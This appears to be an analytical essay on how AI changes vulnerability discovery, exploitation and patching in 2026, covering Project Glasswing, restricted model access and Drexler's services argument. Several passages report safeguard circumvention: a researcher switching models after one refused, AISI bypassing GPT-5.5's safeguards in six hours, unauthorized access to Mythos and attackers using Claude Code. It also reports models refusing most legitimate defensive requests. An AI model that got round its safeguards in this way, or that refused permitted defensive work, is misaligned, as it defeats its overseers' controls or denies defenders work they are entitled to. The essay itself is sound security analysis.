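AI makes it cheaper to turn a patch into an exploit, so programs with fewer users become worth attacking. Suppose an expert charges $10,000 for this work and each vulnerable machine is worth $10 to a criminal. The criminal needs at least 1,000 unpatched machines to recover the cost. If an AI agent can do it for $100, ten machines are enough. These prices are invented, but any drop in the cost lowers the number of machines needed. Users of an obscure program could once be slow to update because few attackers would bother with it, but cheap exploits remove that protection.

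In November 2026, Google reported that an attacker had automated the whole process of turning a patch into an attack. Its investigators found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which used several language models. The system compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a patch announcement, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers do this with no human involved. Comments on the server were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

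The server also held data stolen from victims, but it held other attack tools too, and Markovic doesn't say how many break-ins exploit_agent itself carried out. One comment described the system as a pilot. The finding is therefore good evidence that an attacker had connected all the steps, but it doesn't show much about how often they worked. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which announced the research, also promotes the company's own AI security product, so Google had a reason to stress the threat.

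AI makes exploits easier to write, but it has drawbacks for attackers too. Google says that agent-driven attacks are fast but leave traces that make them easier to catch. Many AI-written exploits that people share don't work, but defenders still have to spend time checking them.

#### When a rumour is enough

Attackers may not need the patch to find a flaw. In August 2026, Madhavapeddy reported that within about ten minutes of OCaml developers sharing a security fix for discussion, someone was testing his website for the kind of mistake the fix addressed. He then found that his own AI agents could rediscover the flaw from only a rough description. One model refused, so he used another. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) relays the argument that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for an AI agent to find it.

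The ten-minute probe is suggestive, but automated scanners check websites for common mistakes all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's experiment is better evidence because it tested the claim directly. However, it tested only one flaw, and he already knew that the flaw existed and roughly where it was, whereas real rumours are often wrong.

The PHP release provided an accidental test. Early in the afternoon of 20 October, Universal Time, the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began to spread online without technical details. PHP's developers responded by announcing the problem and bringing the release forward by a day. That evening Calif, one of the firms that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its exploit, which revealed a little more about them. Amazon saw the first of several new exploits about six hours after the video and 11 hours after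 the numbers appeared, which was 12 hours before the fix came out.

The PHP Foundation thinks the video sped up the attackers' work, so the numbers alone may not have been enough for them. But within half a day several attackers had something to try, even though nobody outside the small group handling the flaws had seen a patch.

Projects usually keep a serious flaw secret, or under embargo, until they can publish a fix. Madhavapeddy argues that embargoes in their current form can't survive when a hint becomes an exploit this quickly. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously and blocking attacks at the network while users update. Secrecy still seems to have delayed attacks on PHP. Its developers had known of the flaws for 54 days before the first known attempt to exploit them, so giving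 up embargoes altogether could have exposed servers much earlier.

### How defenders can find a flaw first and still lose

Suppose an AI tool finds the badge program's missing length check, and the tool's users and the program's maintainers take as long as Wiz and the PHP team did. The conference centre installs updates once a month, and its next update is due 20 days after the fix is released.

| Day | What happens |
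|---|---|
| 0 | The defenders' tool finds the flaw |
| 5 | The defenders report it |
| 33 | The maintainers start work on a fix |
| 63 | The maintainers release the patch |
| 64 | An attacker's agent turns the patch into an exploit |
| 65 | The agent breaks into the conference centre |
| 83 | The conference centre installs the patch |

The defenders knew about the flaw more than two months before the attacker did, but the centre still installed the patch 18 days after the attack. At the average pace of 2018, the attack would have come 63 days after the patch was released, on day 126. On the same monthly routine, the centre would have installed the patch 43 days before the attack.

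Finding the flaw sooner would not have protected the centre, because the attacker starts work when the patch comes out. If the tool had found the flaw a year earlier, every later date would also have been a year earlier, and the agent would still have arrived 18 days before the update. Early discovery helps against attackers who would have found the flaw themselves, but only faster installation or some other barrier helps against those who wait for patches. Switching to weekly updates might not be enough, since the centre could still install the patch as late as day 70.

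A real attacker could take longer to reach a given victim. But even the PaperCut agents, which struck four days after the maker's warning, would have been well ahead of the monthly update.

### Can defenders use up the supply of flaws?

More searching may eventually favour defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict, including one over undiscovered software flaws. In their model, extra investment favours attackers while total investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

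A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the badge program contains ten flaws, and attackers and defenders search equally well, so that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. If every machine installs every patch at once, attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss. The average number of those is

10 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Now consider a machine that never updates. Attackers can use every flaw they find themselves, plus every flaw that the defenders' patches reveal. Only a flaw that both sides miss is safe, so the average number of usable flaws is

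10 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, instant updates | Usable flaws, no updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10.0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when computers are updated instantly, better bug-finding helps attackers at first, then helps defenders once each side finds more than half of the flaws. When a computer isn't updated, better bug-finding only helps attackers. Defenders' own discoveries add to the danger, because attackers can learn from each patch about a flaw that the computer still has.

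In practice, attackers and defenders don't search independently. If both use the same models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so attackers will have fewer flaws that defenders have missed. Who finds a flaw first also matters more, because attackers can exploit it until computers receive the patch.

#### Is the supply running down?

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that any fixed system has a finite number of flaws. But evidence from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, suggests that in mid-2026 defenders were not close to finding them all.

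WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes work by Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduate students at Arizona State University. They found about 300 flaws in the kernel using older GPT models, while a newspaper had credited Anthropic's Mythos model with 479. The count rose to about 600 when they gave several GPT models more structured workflows, and to about 1,000 when they trained the models on the properties of past flaws. By then the team was finding flaws faster than it could write up and report them. Each improvement in method added hundreds of flaws, which suggests that the supply was not nearly exhausted.

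A better test would measure the overlap between separate searches. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, each has found about half of the other's flaws, which implies about 200 findable flaws in total. If they share only one, the total is closer to 10,000. This method assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find, so using similar AI models would probably make the estimate too low. The article doesn't report how many of the Arizona team's flaws were also on Anthropic's list.

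Counts of published fixes aren't falling yet either. Microsoft's monthly updates covered 169 flaws in April 2026, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Tony Anscombe, who wrote the WeLiveSecurity article, hopes the numbers are nearing a peak and that a calmer period will follow, but concedes that he may be too optimistic. The rise is consistent with both his hope and the pessimistic view, because a large clean-up would also begin with a surge. A fall in discoveries while search tools were still improving would be a real sign of progress.

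#### Old devices and new code

Even if defenders found nearly every flaw, some machines would never benefit. A device whose maker has stopped publishing updates is in the same position as the machine in the table's last column, however careful its owner is. PHP's developers did more than most by patching three versions they no longer supported, but owners still had to install those patches. M-Trends reports that espionage groups target routers and VPN equipment, which are hard to monitor because they usually can't run standard software for detecting intruders.

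A slow-updating organisation, such as a hospital that installs every patch after six months, will eventually be rid of today's flaws, but at any moment it is exposed to half a year's worth of published ones. If AI doubles the number of flaws that maintainers fix each month, it also doubles the number on the hospital's machines that attackers can look up. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (April 2026), deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, predicted that code would eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but called the transition a critical window of risk. For the hospital, that window lasts until six months after the surge in fixes ends.

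Defenders may never run out of flaws to fix, because new code brings new flaws. Suppose programmers add 10 flaws a month to a project, and defenders remove 20% of the remaining flaws each month. The total settles at 50, because 20% of 50 is 10. If AI doubles the number of new flaws by helping people write more code, and also doubles the share that defenders remove, the total still settles at 50. It falls only if the share removed grows faster than the number of new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a prediction that AI will create more products to defend, and more complex ones.

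Developers could keep flaws from creating a patch gap by using the same AI tools to find and fix them before each release. Big Sleep's first find in SQLite was fixed at that stage. Anscombe expects developers to work this way, and thinks virtually flaw-free software could become possible as models improve.

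## Did restricting the strongest models give defenders a head start?

Some defenders got a head start, but most of the flaws found during it are still unpatched. From April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their models' most dangerous hacking abilities to defenders they had vetted. Within weeks, a rival model matched much of the performance of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Almost seven months after Mythos Preview launched, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

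### Who received Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that would use it for defence, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their head start began before the announcement.

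Partners could search their own code and open-source software for flaws, test compiled programs, and attack their own systems as an intruder would. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for this work. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to publish results within 90 days.

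On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of them work in power, water, health care or communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### OpenAI's programmes for vetted defenders

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone with safeguards, which it relaxed for vetted users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the models respond to someone checking a fix for the React2Shell vulnerability. With the default safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. For a vetted user, it wrote one but refused to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group that protects critical infrastructure, would do both. OpenAI had trained it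 mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue removes the filters around general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors what they do and requires individuals to log in with a hardware security key. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build the models into their security products. This could help customers that have no security researchers of their own.

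By autumn, the two companies' approaches had become similar. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level. A small group of testers got its advanced security functions first. On 6 October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

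### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 400 of these, along with 1,600 lesser bugs. The update gives examples of fixes, such as 271 bugs in Firefox, but no total for how many flaws the partners had fixed.

The record for open-source software is much fuller. Anthropic used Claude to scan more than 1,000 projects for possible flaws, which it calls candidates. Six outside security firms try to reproduce candidates, rate their severity and write reports for maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request.

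Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message by Coopersmith (2026) to a security mailing list, preserves the earlier figures for reports and patches.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | – | 6,009 |
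| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | no count | no count |

The first big drop comes from the limits of human review, since the firms had examined only a sixth of the candidates. Nearly all of the ones they examined were real flaws, so false alarms explain little of the drop. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers came through them. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed. The other 3,225 reports skipped the firms' check and may include false alarms.

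The 94.2% confirmation rate also overstates how useful the reports were. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes flaws someone had already reported and real bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. The number of patches is a better measure, and it grew much more slowly than the number of reports. Between May and November, Anthropic reported another 3,491 flaws, while maintainers patched another 532. The number of unpatched reported flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

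In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days it normally gives maintainers, it was probably missing some patches that projects had published without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days had run out by 20 August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches in November's total were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no patch. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its count of reports and may still be missing some patches.

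#### Disputes about the figures

Outsiders also doubted the figures. Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic had reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. It does publish a digital fingerprint of many findings, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the details.

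In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, checked that public ledger almost five months into the project. It listed 202 fixed flaws, compared with 421 on the dashboard. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. At launch, Carlini and colleagues had reported much closer agreement between Claude and human experts. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they may have good reason to rate a flaw lower.

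Garrity also counted 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries, more than the number of fixes, and questioned Anthropic's confirmation rate. That count is weaker evidence, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to the details creates a new fingerprint. Projects had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is more telling. Somebody else had found those flaws or removed them by chance while Anthropic's reports were pending.

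#### Sending patches with the reports

Patch the Planet, the programme that OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, tried to reduce maintainers' workload by giving them patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that projects accepted 37 of the programme's 64 proposed code changes in the first week. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and accepted all eight of their fixes themselves within hours of receiving the reports.

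By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and written 679 patches, of which projects had accepted 472. Accepted patches covered 23% of the issues, compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports. The two counts cover different kinds of problem, and the maintainers in Patch the Planet had applied to take part, so they were probably more willing to act. Even with engineers supplying patches, more than three-quarters of the issues had no accepted patch.

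### When did others catch up?

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about 16 days later, around 23 April. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step range in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview, though AISI's later figures list three completions for GPT-5.5. On AISI's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

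But GPT-5.5 was far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. It also had safeguards, though they may not have stopped a determined attacker. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to find a way around them that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from testing the final version. The partners' lead in network attacks may therefore have lasted only weeks, while their lead in writing exploits lasted longer.

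A few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview from the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private chat group guessed the model's web address, apparently with help from someone at an Anthropic contractor. They were still using it two weeks later. The group said it was acting out of curiosity, and Bloomberg reported no attacks. Anthropic found no sign that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

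David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, took the leak of Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that China had already gained access too (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). That is a guess, but Lindner also pointed out that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made some leak very likely.

On 9 June, 63 days after the launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems watch for requests about cybersecurity and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outside hackers competing for rewards found no general way around these safeguards in over 1,000 hours of testing, although Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. The release therefore gave attackers a similar model only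 if they could defeat the safeguards.

Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic suspended both versions because of a US government export-control order, so defenders who had just upgraded lost access to the new model. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations.

#### Models that anyone can download

Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as defenders' preparation time. To measure that lag, AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed model closest to it in performance, then compared their release dates.

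The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models thus lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. They also cost less to run. One attempt at the 32-step range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

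If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would catch up with it between 7 August and 7 November 2026. AISI warns that it can't predict this from its estimate, because the estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones from before the April jump. AISI also considers the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

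Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, provides early evidence. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. British and American government testers found that it could complete the 32-step range. TechInformed reports that it averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, 28.5 for the leading American models of the time and 22 for Mythos Preview in April. Less than four months after Glasswing began, a model intended for public download could sometimes take over a weakly defended network, but it wasn't yet as reliable as Mythos Preview.

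Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that no publicly tested model had solved any CyScenarioBench scenario by the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did a few months later, though the best closed models were still more reliable.

### The head start on one flaw

Defenders' net head start on a flaw is the time until attackers have an equally capable model, minus the time needed to find the flaw, fix it and install the patch.

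Suppose a Glasswing partner starts searching the badge program on 7 April. Finding and confirming the missing length check takes 30 days. Writing the patch takes another 14, the average Anthropic gives for serious flaws. A company that runs the program on its own servers then installs the patch in a day, the conference centre in 30 days and a hospital in 180. From the start of the search, the company has the patch installed after 45 days, the conference centre after 74 and the hospital after 224.

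| Attackers catch up through | Days after launch | Company | Conference centre | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leak, 7 April | 0 | −45 | −74 | −224 |
| GPT-5.5, about 23 April | 16 | −29 | −58 | −208 |
| Fable 5, 9 June | 63 | +18 | −11 | −161 |
| Open-weight models, 4 months | 122 | +77 | +48 | −102 |
| Open-weight models, 7 months | 214 | +169 | +140 | −10 |

A negative number means attackers have an equally capable model before the machine is safe. The first three rows are worst cases, because they assume attackers can get the leaked model or defeat the safeguards on a public one. The open-weight rows are more realistic for attackers in general. On those estimates, the company and the conference centre finish in time, but the hospital never does.

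The result depends heavily on the assumption that a patch takes 14 days to write, which is probably too optimistic. When Anthropic published that 14-day average, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. The average excludes the unpatched flaws, which are likely to take longer. With a four-month lag, the conference centre loses its head start if the patch takes more than 62 days. PHP's developers took 58 days from report to release, which would have given the centre a four-day head start.

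Defenders' lead was almost over, and 4,458 reported flaws still had no patch. Anthropic's November figures date from day 209, five days before the lead would have ended by even the seven-month estimate.

This calculation leaves out the time attackers with an equal model need to find the same flaw, which gives defenders extra time. It also leaves out that attackers can work from the published patch, perhaps with an older model, so restricting Mythos Preview may not protect the conference centre at all during the 30 days before it installs the update.

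### Real repairs, unevenly shared

The restricted model did lead to important repairs. One fixed a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and run a convincing fake bank site. Another fixed a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a stranger crash any machine running it by connecting to it. That flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's list of published flaws also covers the Linux kernel, OpenSSL, the database PostgreSQL and the web server Nginx. Anyone who updates these programs benefits, including people outside Project Glasswing.

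It is less clear how much of this depended on the restricted model, because no comparable group of organisations did the same work without it. Companies that controlled their code could fix many flaws with unrestricted models. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning and fixing code, had used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The companies' flaws may also have been easier to fix or less serious, but the difference suggests that many defenders needed people to make repairs more than they needed a better model.

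The critics' strongest evidence is that few organisations had direct access. Glasswing had about 200 members after June, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. The White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer most because they may not be able to keep up with AI-driven attacks.

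Those outside Project Glasswing could still benefit when a member repaired widely used software, but only if they installed the update. The project therefore gave a worthwhile head start to its members and to people who update popular software quickly. It did much less for organisations that update slowly or use unusual software that no member examined.

### When safeguards refuse defenders

Safeguards on public models also hindered defenders outside these programmes. The same exploit can be used to test a patch or break into a server, and models often can't distinguish between these purposes. Axios reported that many defenders had run into high refusal rates by August. Hugging Face had the same problem while investigating its July intrusion.

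OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one exploit.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test covers the riskiest requests, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% refusal rate doesn't apply to defensive work as a whole. Vetting alone made little difference for advanced tasks, because the model still refused them after OpenAI removed the outer filters. Defenders who needed such work done had to get Daybreak Red.

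As of late November 2026, OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from organisations. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Blue access doesn't relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Many independent researchers and volunteer maintainers therefore can't use the company's strongest tools for testing exploits. Criminals don't need approval to use open-weight models, and when AISI tested the leading ones, safeguards were barely an obstacle.

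## Does the order of arrival show that narrow AI tools precede autonomous agents?

The order of arrival only partly shows that narrow AI tools precede autonomous agents. Machines built to find and fix flaws appeared almost ten years before an agent took over a test network. But those machines wrote exploits too, and by 2026 the best tools for finding flaws were general-purpose agents that could also attack. The record supports the idea that AI masters short, checkable tasks before long ones, but it is much weaker evidence that defence comes first.

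### Drexler's argument

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI was developing as a growing collection of services. Many people who worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, had instead pictured a single agent with its own goals. A translation service, for example, takes in one text, returns another, and is then finished. It could contain a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology and still only translate.

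AI research consists of many separate tasks that developers can automate one at a time. Each success makes the next service easier to build. Developers could therefore build a very wide range of services, including ones that create new services, before anyone builds a superintelligent agent. Anyone able to build such an agent could use the same technology to build services instead, and Drexler sees little reason to prefer the agent.

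Defenders could use these services to prepare before a hostile agent exists. They would run simulated contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, with conditions favouring the attackers, and then deploy the best protections with ample resources. Drexler borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "hacking superpower", which an agent has only if its hacking abilities substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. A well-prepared world could therefore keep a new agent from gaining this superpower.

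Drexler hedges his claim about timing, writing that services "will (or readily could)" come first. "Readily could" means only that developers have the option, which is much harder to refute than a prediction that services will come first. An early response, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), treats the ideas as important but is sceptical about many of the conclusions.

Drexler was writing about superintelligent systems, so the argument applies only loosely to the bug-finders of 2016–2026. But Drexler also expects simpler versions of advanced systems to come first, so the same order should appear on a small scale. In cybersecurity, bounded tools for finding and fixing flaws should mature before agents that carry out intrusions. The argument also implies that the best defensive tools will stay bounded and that defenders will have time to prepare before attackers have anything as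 good.

### From fixed pipelines to a one-paragraph request

A bounded AI service performs a limited task with set inputs, outputs and resources. Defensive systems differ in how much engineers decide in advance about the steps between input and output.

| System | Who chose the steps | What the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits), 2025 | Mostly engineers | A set subtask, such as writing a script that produces test inputs |
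| RoboDuck (Theori), 2025 | Engineers set the stages, and agents chose steps within them | A narrow job and a few specially made tools |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Mostly the model | A program, its source code and a one-paragraph request |

Theori (2025) calls its design "LLM-first" and expected it to improve automatically as language models did. The system could find a flaw, prove it and patch it without fuzzing. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* gives examples in which the agents started with only the code and got no help from people or fuzzers.

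Even so, RoboDuck's agents worked within tight limits. About 99.9% of the warnings from its conventional code analyser were false alarms, so 20,000 warnings would contain roughly 20 real bugs. A language model first scored each warning, at about a tenth of a cent, and an agent then investigated only the top 20%, at about 50 cents each. Processing 20,000 warnings this way would cost about $2,000, compared with $10,000 for sending them all to the agent.

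Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains why the company didn't simply give its agents a command line. An agent that searched the Linux code for the word "main" could get back 9 megabytes of text, far more than it could read, so Theori made tools that fetched a single definition or listed the places that used a function. It also split the job into smaller parts for helper agents. On the badge program, one helper would work out how to pass a name to the program, another would find the code that copies it, and a third would investigate why a long name hadn't caused a crash.

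Anthropic gave Mythos Preview much more freedom. Carlini and colleagues put the model in an isolated copy of a computer with no internet access and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. It chose what to read, ran the program to test its guesses, and reported either a bug or that it had found nothing. Engineers still organised the search from outside. The model ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain bugs, each copy of the model focused on a different file, and a final copy judged whether the reported bug was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems.

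The best tools for finding flaws became more agent-like. The DARPA final suggests that giving models more freedom was already helping in 2025, though mainly with finding flaws. Before the results came out, Trail of Bits classed two of the seven finalists, Theori and Fuzzing Brain (a team based at Texas A&M University), as "AI-first". This was its best guess from interviews, since it hadn't seen its rivals' code. The scores for proofs of flaws in Java are the fairest comparison, because the organisers released nearly all the Java flaws while most systems were still running.

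| Team | Approach to finding flaws | Points for Java proofs | Share of patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | AI-first | 31.6 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | AI-first | 29.7 | 23% |
| Team Atlanta | Mixed | 27.0 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | Traditional tools with AI help | 21.3 | 79% |

The AI-first teams had the two highest Java proof scores in the final, though Team Atlanta might have beaten them if its system hadn't failed on every Apache POI challenge. They also had by far the worst patches of these four teams. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these systems wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates, so the agents' freedom may not be the cause.

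### Other explanations for the order

Defenders could have been ahead for a reason unrelated to narrow tools, such as public money. DARPA gave $2 million to each of the seven teams that reached the 2025 final, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive lists another $8.5 million for the top three, for a total of $22.5 million. If prizes were the main cause, attack tools should have appeared just as early wherever somebody paid for them, and defensive progress should have slowed when the prizes ended.

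Attack tools appeared as early as defensive ones in 2016, when DARPA rewarded exploits as well as patches and the same machines produced both. But defensive progress didn't slow after the 2025 final. Companies paid for their own tools, and AI bug-finding spread fastest in 2026. Prizes therefore probably explain why the first machines came so early, but not the later progress. Governments may also have paid for attack tools they never announced, which would make defenders' lead look longer than it was.

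Access to source code is another possible cause, but it does not seem decisive. The badge program's maintainers can read every line, while an intruder may see only the web page. If this difference were decisive, defensive tools would fail on compiled programs, and attackers would keep up on open-source software, which anyone can read. But the machines of 2016 patched compiled programs without source code, and Mythos Preview could work out exploits for closed-source software.

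Defenders also had a less obvious advantage, which was that some of the preparation had been done for them. Theori says that getting unfamiliar projects to build automatically is hard, and that its system could do it only because Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already packaged them. But attackers can download the same packages. Access to code probably matters most for a company's private software and explains little of the lead on open-source projects.

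#### Automatic checks and short tasks

Automatic checking explains much more of the order. A detector built into a program's test version can confirm whether a reported memory error is real. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs in Anthropic's early batch for Firefox were real. If checking determined the order, AI would mature sooner at tasks where a machine can confirm success than at tasks where a person has to judge the result, whether attackers or defenders benefit.

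Drexler's argument doesn't explain the order within defence. Patching is at least as bounded as finding flaws, but AI patches reached real software about a year after AI bug-finding did. This order fits how easily the results can be checked, since a crash proves that a flaw exists but no simple test proves that a patch is right. Exploits are also easy to check, and models' scores on exploit tests rose quickly in 2026.

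Task length explains why complete AI intrusions came so late better than the difficulty of checking results does, because an agent can easily test whether a stolen password works. If length were the main cause, AI would become capable of short attacks at about the same time as short defensive tasks, and long tasks would come late in both attack and defense.

AI roughly managed short tasks before long ones, in both attack and defence. GPT-4 exploited single flaws on test websites in February 2024, eight months before Big Sleep found its first flaw in SQLite. No model finished AISI's 32-step cyber range until April 2026. On the defensive side, the full process of finding a flaw, repairing it correctly and getting the repair accepted still depends on people.

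People can also make a long task manageable by dividing it up, as Theori did with its helper agents. The GTG-1002 hackers did something similar, so they didn't need a model that could finish a cyber range alone.

Drexler uses "bounded service" to mean a short task with a clear end, so this evidence supports the claim that narrow abilities come before broad ones. Exploiting one flaw is also a narrow task, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that defence comes first.

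#### Safeguards

Safeguards on AI models may also have delayed autonomous attackers. If safeguards were the main cause of the delay, these attackers would lag in real break-ins but not in tests with the safeguards off, and they would catch up once an equally capable open-weight model appeared.

Before April 2026, AI models' lack of skill seems to have limited autonomous attacks more than safeguards did. Safeguards didn't keep GTG-1002 from using Claude Code in 2025. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

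From April, limits on access probably delayed attackers who needed a model that could write difficult exploits. By September, Anthropic had reported that an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, succeeding in 50 of 410 attempts compared with Mythos Preview's 56. That suggests a delay of about five months for this skill, in line with AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. Such a delay is too short to explain why automatic repair came many years before autonomous intrusion.

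### Is a general agent with a limited job still a service?

Drexler could reply that Mythos Preview is no counterexample, because a service is defined by the job it does, not by the technology inside it. A translator with vast general knowledge is still a translator. Likewise, a general model provides a service when it searches one program on an isolated computer, within a budget, and then hands in a report. Drexler's 2019 argument explicitly includes stable, task-focused agents.

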